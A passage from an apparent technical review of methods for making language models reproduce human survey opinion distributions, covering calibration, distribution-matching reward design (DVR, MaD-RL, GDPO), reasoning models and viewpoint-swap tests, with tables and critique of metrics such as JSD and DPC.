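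For simulations that need a separate answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance from the public's answers from 0.46 to 0.36. It also raised the correlation between the simulated differences between Democrats and Republicans and those in Pew's data from 0.57 to 0.68. The higher correlation is better evidence that the viewpoint was used, since almost any added variety would bring such repetitive answers closer to the public's.

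### Correcting the distributions with survey data

If a model's distributions are too extreme, researchers can correct them afterward. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues did this for 15 models in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), using 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health.

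Kambhatla and colleagues split each distribution into separate numbers. Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, while the human shares are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. This provides four training pairs: 60 and 25, 20 and 50, 20 and 10, and 0 and 15. They trained regressions to predict the human share from the model's probability, then rescaled the outputs to add up to 100%. They used 80% of the questions for training and tested the regressions on held-out questions.

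Scores are based on the Wasserstein distance and range from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match. The table averages the scores of five models over the three surveys.

| Source of the distribution | Group not named: before | After | Group named: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 80.1 | 85.1 | 81.1 | 86.2 |
| Five sampled answers | 64.0 | 84.6 | 64.0 | 84.7 |
| Answers to five paraphrases | 64.1 | 84.6 | 66.4 | 84.8 |

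The correction added 5 to 21 points, while naming the group added at most 1.1 points once the distributions were corrected. When the prompt didn't name a group, the prediction for a question was the same for every group, before and after the correction. Most of the improvement therefore required no information about the viewpoint.

The correction can't restore a missing difference between groups, because the regression takes only a probability as input, not the group or the question. If a model predicts the same distribution for two groups, the corrected distributions will also be the same. The correction can shrink or widen a difference the model already predicts, but it applies the same rule to every group.

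Results by world region fit this account. Kambhatla and colleagues used stated percentages from prompts that didn't name the region, so all the regions shared one prediction per question. After correction, the average score rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa and from 73.3 to 83.9 for South America, but fell from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe and from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand. The correction moved the shared prediction from one that suited some wealthy regions toward one that suited the regions as a whole.

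When the prompt named no group, the World Values Survey predictions of Claude, Llama and Mistral scored 75.2, 64.6 and 72.8 before correction, and all scored exactly 80.3 after it. The regressions may have learned to output nearly the same number whatever the model predicted. After rescaling, that would give every answer an equal probability, and all three models would get the score of a uniform guess.

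Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that models exaggerate the differences between groups and that the correction reduces the exaggeration. That may be true when the prompt names the group, but they don't compare the size of the models' differences with those between the human groups. They expect a separate correction for each group to work better. Separate corrections could at least give groups different distributions where the model gave them the same one.

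### Matching disagreement without knowing who disagrees

Calibration can also be a goal of training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward function learns to give the preferred one a higher score. A single reward function has to rank one response above the other, so it can't represent an even split among those people.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several reward functions with different weights instead. The share of the total weight that favors response $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

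$$\hat p(y_1\succ y_2)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(y_1)>r_j(y_2)]$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of reward function $r_j$, and the bracket counts as 1 if that function prefers $y_1$ and 0 if not. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if this share equals the share of people who prefer $y_1$, for every pair of responses. Halpern and colleagues measure any failure by the average squared difference between the two shares.

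The training data are *soft labels*. If three of four annotators prefer a response, the label is 0.75, where ordinary training would often round it to 1. The first reward function learns from these labels, and each new one learns from the remaining error. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of annotators.

The method doesn't need data on who disagreed, because the definition of calibration involves only the share of people on each side. Very different populations can produce the same shares. Suppose half of the annotators prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, and half prefer a short reply to a long one. The people who like blunt replies may also like short ones, or they may like long ones. The shares are 50–50 either way, so a pair of reward functions built on either assumption is perfectly calibrated.

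A set of reward functions that reproduces the base rates for each comparison is useful when a dataset doesn't identify its annotators, and it avoids forcing people into fixed demographic groups. But a function in the set need not represent the views of any real person or group. To answer from a particular person's viewpoint, a system would still need to find out which function, if any, fits that person.

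Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight reward functions on four datasets. On all four, the first two to four functions were enough to beat the lowest error that any single reward function could achieve. That limit is easy to beat where people are closely divided. A set that split 50–50 on every comparison would beat it whenever the average majority was below 75%, and in one dataset, MultiPref, the average majority was 63%. The result for a dataset of Reddit summaries is more convincing because the average majority there was 84%, so a constant 50–50 split would have had an error well above the limit.

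### Does reasoning help a model predict disagreement?

Reasoning might help a model consider why people disagree, or it might lead the model to settle on one answer. Ni and colleagues tested this by asking models what share of annotators would choose a label in tasks covering hate speech, emotions in online comments, and preferences between chatbot responses. They compared ordinary RLHF models with reasoning models built on the same base models. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RLVR, and smaller models derived from it.

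The table gives the average total variation distance on items that divided the annotators, for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Chatbot preference | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, no reasoning | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| RLHF, prompted to reason | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| R1 models | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |

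On all five tasks, the R1 models did worse than the RLHF models that were prompted to reason. Across 50 comparisons, with and without worked examples, the R1 models beat the RLHF models in only 18%. Making most of the R1 models reason for longer rarely helped significantly. But prompting the RLHF models to reason helped on all five tasks, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. In 85% of the 40 items that Ni and colleagues read closely, the R1 models focused on the labeling guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them in the same way, while the RLHF models considered people's different backgrounds.

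These figures are weaker evidence against RLVR itself than they appear. DeepSeek made the smaller R1 models by fine-tuning on R1's outputs, so only the largest one had RLVR training of its own. A model could also do better on this test just by being less confident, because the minority label had between a third and half of the votes on every item. A predictor that always said 50% would therefore be off by at most 0.17, which is lower than every average error in the table.

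On randomly chosen items, the R1 models were closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons. But they were better at telling which items people disagreed about in only 40%, and that difference was not statistically significant. The second measure is closer to resolution, since constant hedging doesn't improve it.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a small benefit from reasoning. They used natural language inference items, each labeled by 100 people, and compared seven reasoning models' token probabilities with the human labels before and after the models reasoned. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, where lower means closer, fell in 19 of 21 model-dataset combinations. For one Qwen model on one dataset, it fell from 0.093 to 0.080.

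They also gave each model the reasoning written by the others. On that dataset, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in JSD, while the choice of model explained 83% of the variation in JSD. The text largely determined which answer the model ranked first but had much less influence on how the model spread its probability over the answers.

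These findings are compatible with Ni and colleagues' results because Chen, Hu and colleagues compared each model with itself. They therefore measured the effect of writing out the reasoning, not the effect of the training that produced a reasoning model. A model's reasoning can also reflect disagreement that its answers don't fully capture. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 reasoned for longer on items where people's judgments varied more (correlation 0.50). Even so, the models' distributions differed more from human distributions than human distributions differed from each other.

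None of these tests asked a model to answer as a particular person. In studies that did, reasoning made little difference to accuracy. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) found that turning on reasoning changed accuracy by at most two points, though it raised the variation in one model's answers from 83% to 93% of the human level. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), Pew Research Center found similar match rates at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

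Reasoning may have a larger effect when a model has to predict a named group's distribution. When Kambhatla and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason first, its score fell from 91.9 to 80.3 on OpinionQA and from 89.0 to 79.7 on the Wellcome survey. Without the group's name, the same instruction lowered its score by less than two points on each survey. In one case, Claude reasoned that men report more confidence in their scientific knowledge than women, then predicted a distribution more skewed than the real one. Like the exaggerating forecaster, it used the group but overstated the difference, which lowers the score. But giving Claude five worked examples instead of asking it to reason lowered its scores by about as much, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

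## Rewards for matching the distribution of answers

An exact-match reward pushes a model toward the majority answer. Researchers can partly counter this by also rewarding the model for giving each answer as often as people do. Ma and colleagues trained a model this way, and its answers matched those of demographic groups more closely, with no clear loss of accuracy. They also found that a predictor can match the groups' answers almost perfectly without using any information about who is answering.

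### Why a distribution is hard to reward

A distribution describes many answers, but GRPO requires a reward for each answer. If 60% of Democrats say "more", a single prediction of "more" can't show whether the model's predictions match that distribution.

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that a model learns nothing if every response in a sampled batch gets the same score, based on how far the batch's distribution is from the human one. Subtracting the batch mean from identical rewards leaves every advantage at zero.

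They also tried splitting 256 responses into four batches of 64 and comparing the batches' scores. The task was to sample from a distribution described in the prompt, such as flips of a biased coin. On most of the training tasks, the median total variation distance started and ended at 0.55. Even a perfect sampler rarely matches the distribution exactly in 64 draws, so this reward doesn't always give the most faithful model the best score.

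What works better is to score each response by whether its own answer is too rare or too common:

$$r(k)=p(k)-f(k)$$

Here $p(k)$ is the share of people who give answer $k$, and $f(k)$ is the share of the model's responses that give it. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) derives this reward from half the squared distance between the two distributions, $\tfrac12\sum_k (f(k)-p(k))^2$. The gap $p(k)-f(k)$ is the negative derivative of this expression with respect to $f(k)$, so on average the reward moves the model in the direction that shrinks the distance fastest.

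An exact-match reward averages $p(k)$, so this reward differs only in subtracting $f(k)$. Once the model outputs "more" as often as Democrats do, outputting it more often doesn't increase the reward. In the earlier batch of five "more", two "about right" and one "less", the gaps are −0.025, +0.05 and −0.025, so this reward slightly discourages "more", which the exact-match reward encouraged.

Small batches distort the gap because each response counts toward its own frequency. Arabi and colleagues instead compare each response only with the others. For the one "less" response among the eight, this changes the gap from −0.025 to +0.10, because none of the other seven is "less". They show that counting the response itself pushes the model to concentrate on fewer answers.

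Their method also worked on opinion questions. They trained a small Qwen model on descriptions of urns and on GlobalOpinionQA questions, with the correct probabilities written in the prompt. On test prompts that included the probabilities, training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond sampling noise. It removed 56% to 69% when the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them from the respondent's country or the balls in the urn. Only the prompts without probabilities test what the model knows about a country's opinions.

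The squared distance gives only a small penalty when a model underuses a rare answer. Suppose 10% of people say "less" but the model says it only 1% of the time. The gap is 0.09, and it would be only 0.10 if the model never said "less". Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a reward based on the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. The logarithm is 2.3 in this case and keeps growing as the model says "less" more rarely. When they trained a model to solve mathematics and programming problems in set proportions of languages, the squared distance gave the worst fit in four of six comparisons. With all the distribution rewards, the models' median accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 points lower than after training on correctness alone.

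### How DVR works

Surveys add another difficulty. The twelve-attribute descriptions that Ma and colleagues use are so detailed that too few people fit each one to estimate its distribution. Their method, Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards (DVR), therefore uses broader groups, each defined by one attribute, such as Democrats or people aged 30 to 49. The whole public also counts as a group. Training works as follows:

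1. Before training, a program calculates how often each group gave each answer to each question. It leaves out any group with fewer than 50 answers to a question.
2. In each round, the model samples eight answers for each of 16 respondents. Each answer counts toward the model's frequencies for all of that respondent's groups.
3. With 174 training questions, two respondents in the same round rarely have the same question. The program therefore keeps a running estimate for each question and group, made up of 80% of the old estimate and 20% of the latest frequencies.
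4. The program picks one of the respondent's groups at random. Each of the eight answers earns the gap between the human share and the updated estimate for that group.
5. The program adds 1 if the answer matches the respondent's own, and 0.1 if the response has the right format.

Suppose the program picks "Democrat" for someone answering the assistance question, and the model has been saying "more" too often.

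| | "More" | "About right" | "Less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Democrats | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model's running estimate before | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| The eight new samples | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Updated estimate | 0.765 | 0.17 | 0.065 |
| Gap | −0.165 | +0.13 | +0.035 |

If this respondent said "more" in the survey, each "more" sample earns 1 − 0.165 = 0.835, each "about right" sample earns 0.13 and the one "less" sample earns 0.035. The format reward is the same for all eight samples, so centering removes it. After centering and division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.72, −1.12 and −1.37. With the exact-match reward alone, they would be +0.72, −1.21 and −1.21. These values are slightly smaller than those in the earlier table because Ma and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight. The distribution reward barely changes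 this update because the exact-match reward is so much larger.

The distribution reward matters more when every sample gets the same accuracy reward. Suppose the respondent said "less", and the model sampled six "more" and two "about right". All eight are wrong, so an exact-match reward alone provides no training signal. In DVR, the gaps still differ between the two answers, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies that difference. Each "more" gets an advantage of −0.54 and each "about right" gets +1.62. But if all eight samples give the same answer, neither reward has any effect because every sample earns the same amount.

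When the answers form a scale, as these three do, DVR adds up the gaps along the scale. For answer $k$ it uses

$$\sum_{j\ge k}\big(F_p(j)-F_f(j)\big)$$

where $F_p(j)$ and $F_f(j)$ are the shares of people and of the model's responses that chose option $j$ or an earlier one. In the example, "more" earns −0.20, "about right" −0.035 and "less" 0. "Less" now earns the most because the model's answers as a whole lie too far toward the other end.

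Adding the two rewards doesn't make the model fully match the human distribution. If all Democrats share one prompt, and we ignore the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the adjustment for scales, the average reward for an answer is $2p(k)-f(k)$. Training then settles at 80% "more", 20% "about right" and 0% "less", where "more" and "about right" both earn 0.4 and "less" would earn 0.2. This is less extreme than always answering "more", but the model still never answers "less", which one Democrat in ten chose.

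Real prompts differ, so the model can also match the Democrats' shares by always predicting "more" for some Democrats and "less" for others. To earn the accuracy reward as well, it has to use the rest of each description to work out which Democrats give which answer. The combined reward therefore favors using more of the viewpoint, although training may not find this solution.

### What the experiment found

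Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, three times with each method, with a different random seed each time. They ran one test on new respondents to the training questions and another on 65 new questions from a Pew poll on biomedical and food issues. Some of the same people may have taken part in that poll, because Pew draws on a single panel.

They measured three things. The first is accuracy. The second is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD), which compares the model's distribution $f$ with the human distribution $p$ through their average, $m=(f+p)/2$:

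$$\text{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_k f(k)\ln\frac{f(k)}{m(k)}+\tfrac12\sum_k p(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{m(k)}$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Ma and colleagues averaged it over all pairs of question and group.

The third is the *distinctive profile correlation* (DPC), which measures whether the model's groups differ from one another in the way real groups do. For every question, group and answer, it takes the group's share minus the whole public's share, once for the model and once for people:

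$$\text{DPC}=\text{corr}\big(f_{q,g}(k)-f_{q,\text{all}}(k),\;\; p_{q,g}(k)-p_{q,\text{all}}(k)\big)$$

In Pew's figures, Democrats chose "more" 19 points more often than the public as a whole, and Republicans chose it 20 points less often. DPC is high if the model's answers for Democrats and Republicans differ from its overall answer in the same directions. A model that gives every group the same distribution has a DPC of about zero.

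Two predictors in the comparison have no survey training. The blind marginal draws every answer from the question's base rates, and "zero-shot" is the original Qwen model. KL-SFT is supervised fine-tuning on group distributions, and RLVR is DVR without the distribution reward.

| Method | New respondents: accuracy | JSD | DPC | New questions: accuracy | JSD | DPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind marginal | 46.4% | 0.0071 | −0.001 | 51.3%* | 0.0062* | 0.012* |
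| Zero-shot | 39.9% | 0.1688 | 0.218 | 51.5% | 0.1198 | 0.231 |
| KL-SFT | 47.2% | 0.0075 | 0.077 | 45.9% | 0.0309 | 0.062 |
| RLVR | 51.6% | 0.1036 | 0.301 | 53.5% | 0.1030 | 0.310 |
| DVR | 52.4% | 0.0679 | 0.329 | 53.1% | 0.0879 | 0.328 |

\* Uses the real base rates of the test questions, which a model would not have.

Compared with RLVR, DVR reduced JSD by 34.5% for new respondents and 14.6% on new questions. It also had a slightly higher DPC in all three pairs of runs on both tests. The accuracy differences are too small to mean much, since RLVR's accuracy for new respondents ranged from 50.2% to 52.3% across runs.

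Results by demographic group from one pair of runs suggest that DVR improved the base rates more reliably than the differences between groups. JSD fell for every group on both tests, but DPC rose for only 36 of 55 groups with new respondents and 35 of 54 on new questions. On the new questions, DPC fell for all four age groups.

### A near-perfect fit that ignores demographics

Judged by JSD alone, the blind marginal is the best predictor in the table. For new respondents, its JSD is about a tenth of DVR's, even though it assigns the same odds to everyone who answers a question. Its JSD is low because most of the groups, such as men, Southerners and married people, include people of every political view and answer most questions much as the whole public does. The average JSD therefore depends mainly on whether a model matches the base rates, and large differences between the parties on some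 questions have little effect on it.

KL-SFT fits almost as well as the blind marginal, but its DPC of 0.077 is lower than the original model's 0.218. Ma and colleagues' training method probably explains part of the difference. The prompt lists all of the respondent's attributes, but the target is the distribution for one of their groups, which is picked at random and not identified in the prompt. The best prediction is therefore the average of the distributions for all the respondent's groups.

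Suppose a Democrat belongs to 13 groups, one for each attribute plus the whole public. If 60% of Democrats and 41% of each of the other groups say "more", the average is about 42.5%. A 19-point difference has shrunk to 1.5 points. (Related attributes such as ideology would keep it somewhat larger.)

DPC ignores the size of differences, so an exact DPC would not fall if they all shrank equally. But Ma and colleagues estimate it from sampled answers. With 30 test respondents in a group and eight answers each, chance alone moves a share by about 3 percentage points, enough to hide a difference of 1.5 points. KL-SFT's low DPC therefore reflects what this version of the method learned, and does not show that fitting distributions always erases group differences.

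DVR also picks a group at random, but it doesn't have to average the groups, because it corrects each group's pooled frequencies and these can all match the human shares at once.

### What accuracy and DPC show about the viewpoint

RLVR and DVR were both more accurate than the blind marginal, but a model could achieve that by always giving each question's majority answer, as the earlier calculation for new respondents showed. The same is true on the new questions. Ma and colleagues don't report a majority-answer baseline for these, but it would be right between 51% and 72% of the time, and no model in the table scored above 54%. Accuracy therefore doesn't show that either model used the respondents' descriptions.

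DPC is better evidence because a model that gave everyone the same majority answer would show no differences between groups, so it couldn't reach RLVR's score of 0.301. RLVR also scored 0.310 on new questions, which it couldn't have done by memorizing each group's answers during training.

Much of this ability was there before training, when DPC was already 0.218 for new respondents and 0.231 on new questions. The RLVR reward may not account for all of the increase, because RLVR started from a model that Ma and colleagues had already fine-tuned on examples of Qwen's own reasoning that ended in the respondent's recorded answer. They don't report this model's DPC, so the effects of the fine-tuning and the reward can't be separated. DVR started from the same model, so the comparison between RLVR and DVR doesn't have this problem.

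A question about how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence shows the kind of error DPC can detect. Among real respondents, 52% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans said "a great deal". DVR gave 51% and 25%, a gap that was too small but in the right direction. RLVR reversed the gap, with 46% for Democrats and 50% for Republicans. Over all groups, DVR's DPC on this question was 0.473 and RLVR's was 0.163. Ma and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, and it had only 90 test respondents, so it isn't typical of the size of the improvement.

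DPC would not penalize DVR for making the difference too small, as long as it shrank the other differences by the same factor. It would also give a perfect score to a model that caricatured the groups by doubling every difference. JSD penalizes such errors but mixes them with errors in the base rates. Researchers could separate the two by reporting the slope of the model's departures against the human ones, which would be 1 if the sizes were right on average.

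The experiment covers one dataset, one small model and one set of reward weights. DVR also doesn't check combinations of attributes, so it could match the answers of Republicans and of young people separately while getting the answers of young Republicans wrong.

A reward for matching the distribution of answers to each question also doesn't check how a person's answers fit together. A model can match the shares on every question and still combine opinions that real people seldom hold together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues that researchers should also compare the correlations between questions, since theories of cultural values rest on patterns across many answers.

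### Training on one named group at a time

KL-SFT adapts a method from Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. Their original version avoids the averaging problem because each prompt names only one group, such as people in the South, and the target is that group's distribution. They trained models on 3,229 Pew questions and 22 groups by minimizing

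$$\sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{\hat p(k)}$$

where $\hat p(k)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $k$. This is the forward KL divergence, and it penalizes a model heavily for giving little probability to an answer that many people chose.

The trained models did well on polls they had not seen. For Llama 2 7B, the average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA fell from 0.173 to 0.106. On the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs, it fell from 0.206 to 0.121. A uniform guess scored 0.178 on OpinionQA, and a fresh sample of the real respondents would score about 0.031.

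Training on only each group's most common answer, the target that Zhang, McKeown and Muresan used, helped much less, leaving the distance on OpinionQA at 0.163. Starting from a chat model made little difference to the final result on OpinionQA. The chat version of Llama scored 0.308 before training, far worse than a uniform guess, but 0.109 afterward. On the General Social Survey, the chat version did clearly worse than the base model after training, scoring 0.148 against 0.121.

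These distances don't show how much the models used the groups' names, because Suh and colleagues didn't compare them with a predictor that gives every group the whole public's distribution. The gains were similar across the 22 groups, and almost as large for age groups that were not in the training data. Better estimates of the base rates could produce that pattern even if the models didn't use the groups' names.

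Suh and colleagues therefore also compared the predictions for one group with the real answers of another. Real groups' answers differ more as the gap in education between them grows. The trained model's predictions for one education level differed from the real answers of other levels in a similar pattern, although the training data included only two of the six levels. The untrained model's predictions did not show this pattern. This is good evidence that training on distributions can teach a model to use a group's name, at least when the prompt and the target refer to the same group.

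Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, addressed disagreement in longer replies. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. When members of a group prefer opposite responses, their pairs partly cancel out and the model learns the majority's preference. In the paper's experiments, DPO increasingly favored responses that expressed the majority's opinion over those the minority preferred.

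Their alternative, *Group Distributional Preference Optimization* (GDPO), has the model first give an opinion, such as "somewhat good job", and then write a text that expresses it. One part of the training loss trains the model to give each opinion as often as the group holds it. The other applies DPO to the text once the opinion is fixed, so people with opposite opinions no longer contribute conflicting preferences for the same choice.

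Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on GlobalOpinionQA questions with answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is on a different scale from Ma and colleagues' JSD. For the model Pythia-2.8B, the distance was 0.068 to 0.087 after GDPO, 0.122 to 0.137 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.328 to 0.386 after DPO.

GDPO needs a separate model for each group, which Yao and colleagues list as a limitation. The model for Pakistan therefore only has to learn Pakistan's base rates and never has to change its answers in response to a stated viewpoint. GDPO prevents the majority from crowding out everyone else, but a good score doesn't show that the model could answer for another country or for a particular group of Pakistanis.

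### Distribution matching on moral dilemmas

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest that matching a distribution is unnecessary. The researchers trained models on MoReBench, a benchmark of moral reasoning. One part presents real-world dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within a named ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. They compared FlowRL, which aims to spread probability over many good responses, with four algorithms that maximize reward. The table shows the average score of a single response, out of 1.

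| Method | Qwen, dilemmas | Qwen, theories | Llama, dilemmas | Llama, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

DAPO, a reward-maximizing method, did best throughout. But FlowRL beat GRPO, which also maximizes reward, in all four columns, so the results don't show that reward maximization is better in general. DAPO also differs from GRPO in how it limits updates and selects prompts, and these differences may explain its lead.

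The task also differs from predicting opinions because MoReBench has no human answer distribution to match. A judge model scores each response against criteria that experts wrote, such as whether it considers the people affected. When the average of this score is also the test metric, a method that maximizes it has an advantage over FlowRL, which deliberately keeps some probability on lower-scoring responses.

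Such criteria can also reward one kind of answer even when people would disagree about the dilemma. In one case, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a poor dress. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared six responses from three trained models, and all six recommended an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand. A later version of the paper, *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, adds that the results "do not imply that diversity is unimportant in alignment".

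FlowRL wouldn't reproduce human shares on a survey either, unless researchers changed its reward. Its target probability for each response is proportional to $\exp(\beta r)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the target favors high rewards. Suppose the reward for each answer is the share of Democrats who chose it, which is the average exact-match reward for that answer. With $\beta=1$ the target is about 43% "more", 32% "about right" and 26% "less", and with $\beta=10$ it is 95%, 5% and 1%. No value of $\beta$ gives the human shares of 60/30/10. Using the logarithm of the human share as the reward, with $\beta=1$, would make the target match them.

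## Removing or swapping the viewpoint to see whether predictions change

Researchers can test directly whether a model uses a viewpoint by deleting it from the prompt, replacing it with a wrong one, or adding more detail to it, while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. A model that relies only on a base-rate shortcut will give the same answers with each version.

How much the answers should change depends on how much the human groups differ. If a prompt for the assistance question changes from "Democrat" to "Republican", the share of "more" answers should fall by 39 points, because 60% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans answered "more". On whether to leave Social Security benefits uncut, the same swap should change the share by only 6 points. A model whose answers hardly change on that question is right, so researchers need to compare the change in the model's answers with the difference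 between the human groups.

Deleting the viewpoint shows whether it improves the model's predictions, but other details in the prompt may still reveal it. Swapping the viewpoint keeps the prompt's length and format the same, so a change in the answers must come from the content. Researchers can compare the answers after the swap with those of the original respondents and those of the people the new label describes. A model that uses the viewpoint should do worse on the first comparison and well on the second. Berdoz and colleagues applied a similar idea to training by inverting answers. Adding detail about a respondent shows whether the model can predict that person's views and not just the group's, as long as the detail doesn't contain the answer.

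Sampled answers vary from run to run, so a change counts only if it is larger than the change between two runs of the same prompt. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which swaps one profile field at a time, such as gender or education, shows that the apparent size of a change also depends on how the effect size is calculated. Suppose a swap shifts respondents' scores by about 0.05 points on average, the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.05, and real people's scores have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts gives an effect of 1.0, which looks huge. Dividing the average shift by the human standard deviation gives 0.05, and only this figure can be compared with the real gap between groups.

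Most of the researchers below prompted existing models instead of training them on survey answers, so their results show what a model can do with a viewpoint before a reward changes the model.

### What a country's name adds

Wang (2026) ran all three tests in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey across 30 countries. (This is not the Wang who led *Necessary for What?*.) Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered on behalf of 685 respondents per country. The full prompt described each respondent with 20 facts, including country, education, income and political orientation.

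For each question, Wang correlated the model's 30 country averages with the real ones. The table gives the median correlation across the 42 questions for Qwen, which did better than Llama.

| Information in the prompt | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts | 0.44 |

The whole improvement came from naming the country, so Qwen was not just giving every country the same answers. More detail did not consistently help, and the correlation fell when Wang added political and socioeconomic facts to the basic profile that included the country.

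In the swap test, Wang gave every respondent the wrong country and left the other facts unchanged. On questions whose scales run in the usual direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right country name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The model must have used the name, because a wrong name lowered the correlation more than removing it did.

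The answers didn't move to match the named country, though. Scoring them against that country instead of the real one improved the correlation by a median of 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the name alone had decided the answers, this score should have been close to 0.56. This result doesn't fit well with Wang's conclusion that the name acts as an assumption about a whole country, which the model doesn't revise in light of the other details. Those details may have pulled the answers back toward the real country, or the contradictory profiles may have confused the model.

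Those facts do carry information about the country. A classifier that read the profiles without the country's name identified the right country 29% of the time, compared with 3% for always guessing the same one. Deleting the name therefore removes only part of the viewpoint, so the test understates how much the viewpoint matters.

*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) reports a more successful swap on the same round of the survey. It used FR-LLM, a system designed to simulate survey respondents, and changed only the country in the prompt. Across 216 country-question combinations, the changes in the model's averages correlated at 0.655 with the real differences between countries. They went in the right direction 72% of the time when the effect was larger than 0.02. Removing all background information raised the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answers and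 the human ones from 0.024 to 0.042. These results are good evidence that a model can use a country as a viewpoint, although the correlation doesn't show whether the changes were the right size.

#### Individuals and levels

Wang's models distinguished between countries but not between people within them. Within a country, the median correlation between predicted and actual answers was at most 0.028 for every model, whether the prompt asked it to answer as the person or to predict the person's answers. A regression on age, gender, education, income and left–right position reached 0.210.

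The regression had the advantage of learning from the survey's own answers, but it still explained only about 4% of the variation between people in the same country. No predictor that relies on a few such facts is therefore likely to do well. Qwen explained less than 0.1%. When Wang repeated a run, 95% of the variation in Qwen's answers within countries turned out to be random.

Qwen's country averages were also too high in all 30 countries, and with the full profile their spread between countries was only 28% of the real spread. Wang compared Qwen's averages with a predictor that uses no language model and assigns each country the average answer of its neighbors. This predictor's median correlation was 0.55, about the same as Qwen's with the country's name alone, but it predicted levels much better. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, its median error was 0.056, compared with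 0.180 for Qwen, and it was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. It needs survey data from other countries, so it can't replace a model on a question nobody has asked yet.

A single correlation over all 1,260 combinations of country and question would have hidden most of these problems. For Qwen with the full profile, that correlation was 0.82, while the median correlation within individual questions was 0.44. The pooled figure mostly reflects differences between questions in scale and typical answer, so a model that gave every country the same answer to each question could also score well.

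### Scales that the model read backwards

For 39 of the 42 questions, Wang's main prompts gave the answer scale only as a range of numbers, such as "Scale: 1-5". One survey question asks whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, with 1 meaning strong agreement. Qwen apparently took higher numbers to mean more agreement, and its ranking of the countries was almost the reverse of the real one (a correlation of −0.82). It ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, and on ten of those, higher numbers meant less of what the question asked about.

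This error can make a useful viewpoint seem to worsen predictions. Adding the country's name to an otherwise full profile raised the correlation on 27 of the 29 questions with ordinary scales, but on only one of the 13 with reversed scales. On the reversed scales, a model scores worse the more accurately it ranks countries by tolerance.

Wang then labeled both ends of the scale in words on 22 of the questions. With these labels, the country's name helped on every question with an ordinary scale and on 8 of the 10 reversed ones in the main comparison. Adding the name raised Qwen's median correlation from 0.39 to 0.64. Llama showed a similar pattern, so the problem was mostly the format rather than the models' knowledge of the countries. Labeling the scale was also the only change that improved predictions for individuals, from 0.010 to 0.079.

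Anyone who deletes or swaps a viewpoint should first check that the model reads the scale correctly. Multiple-choice prompts that spell out every option prevent misreadings of the scale, but when a prompt asks only for a number, a reward that compares numbers would penalize a model that understands the group's view but misreads the scale.

### Adding demographics to the prompt

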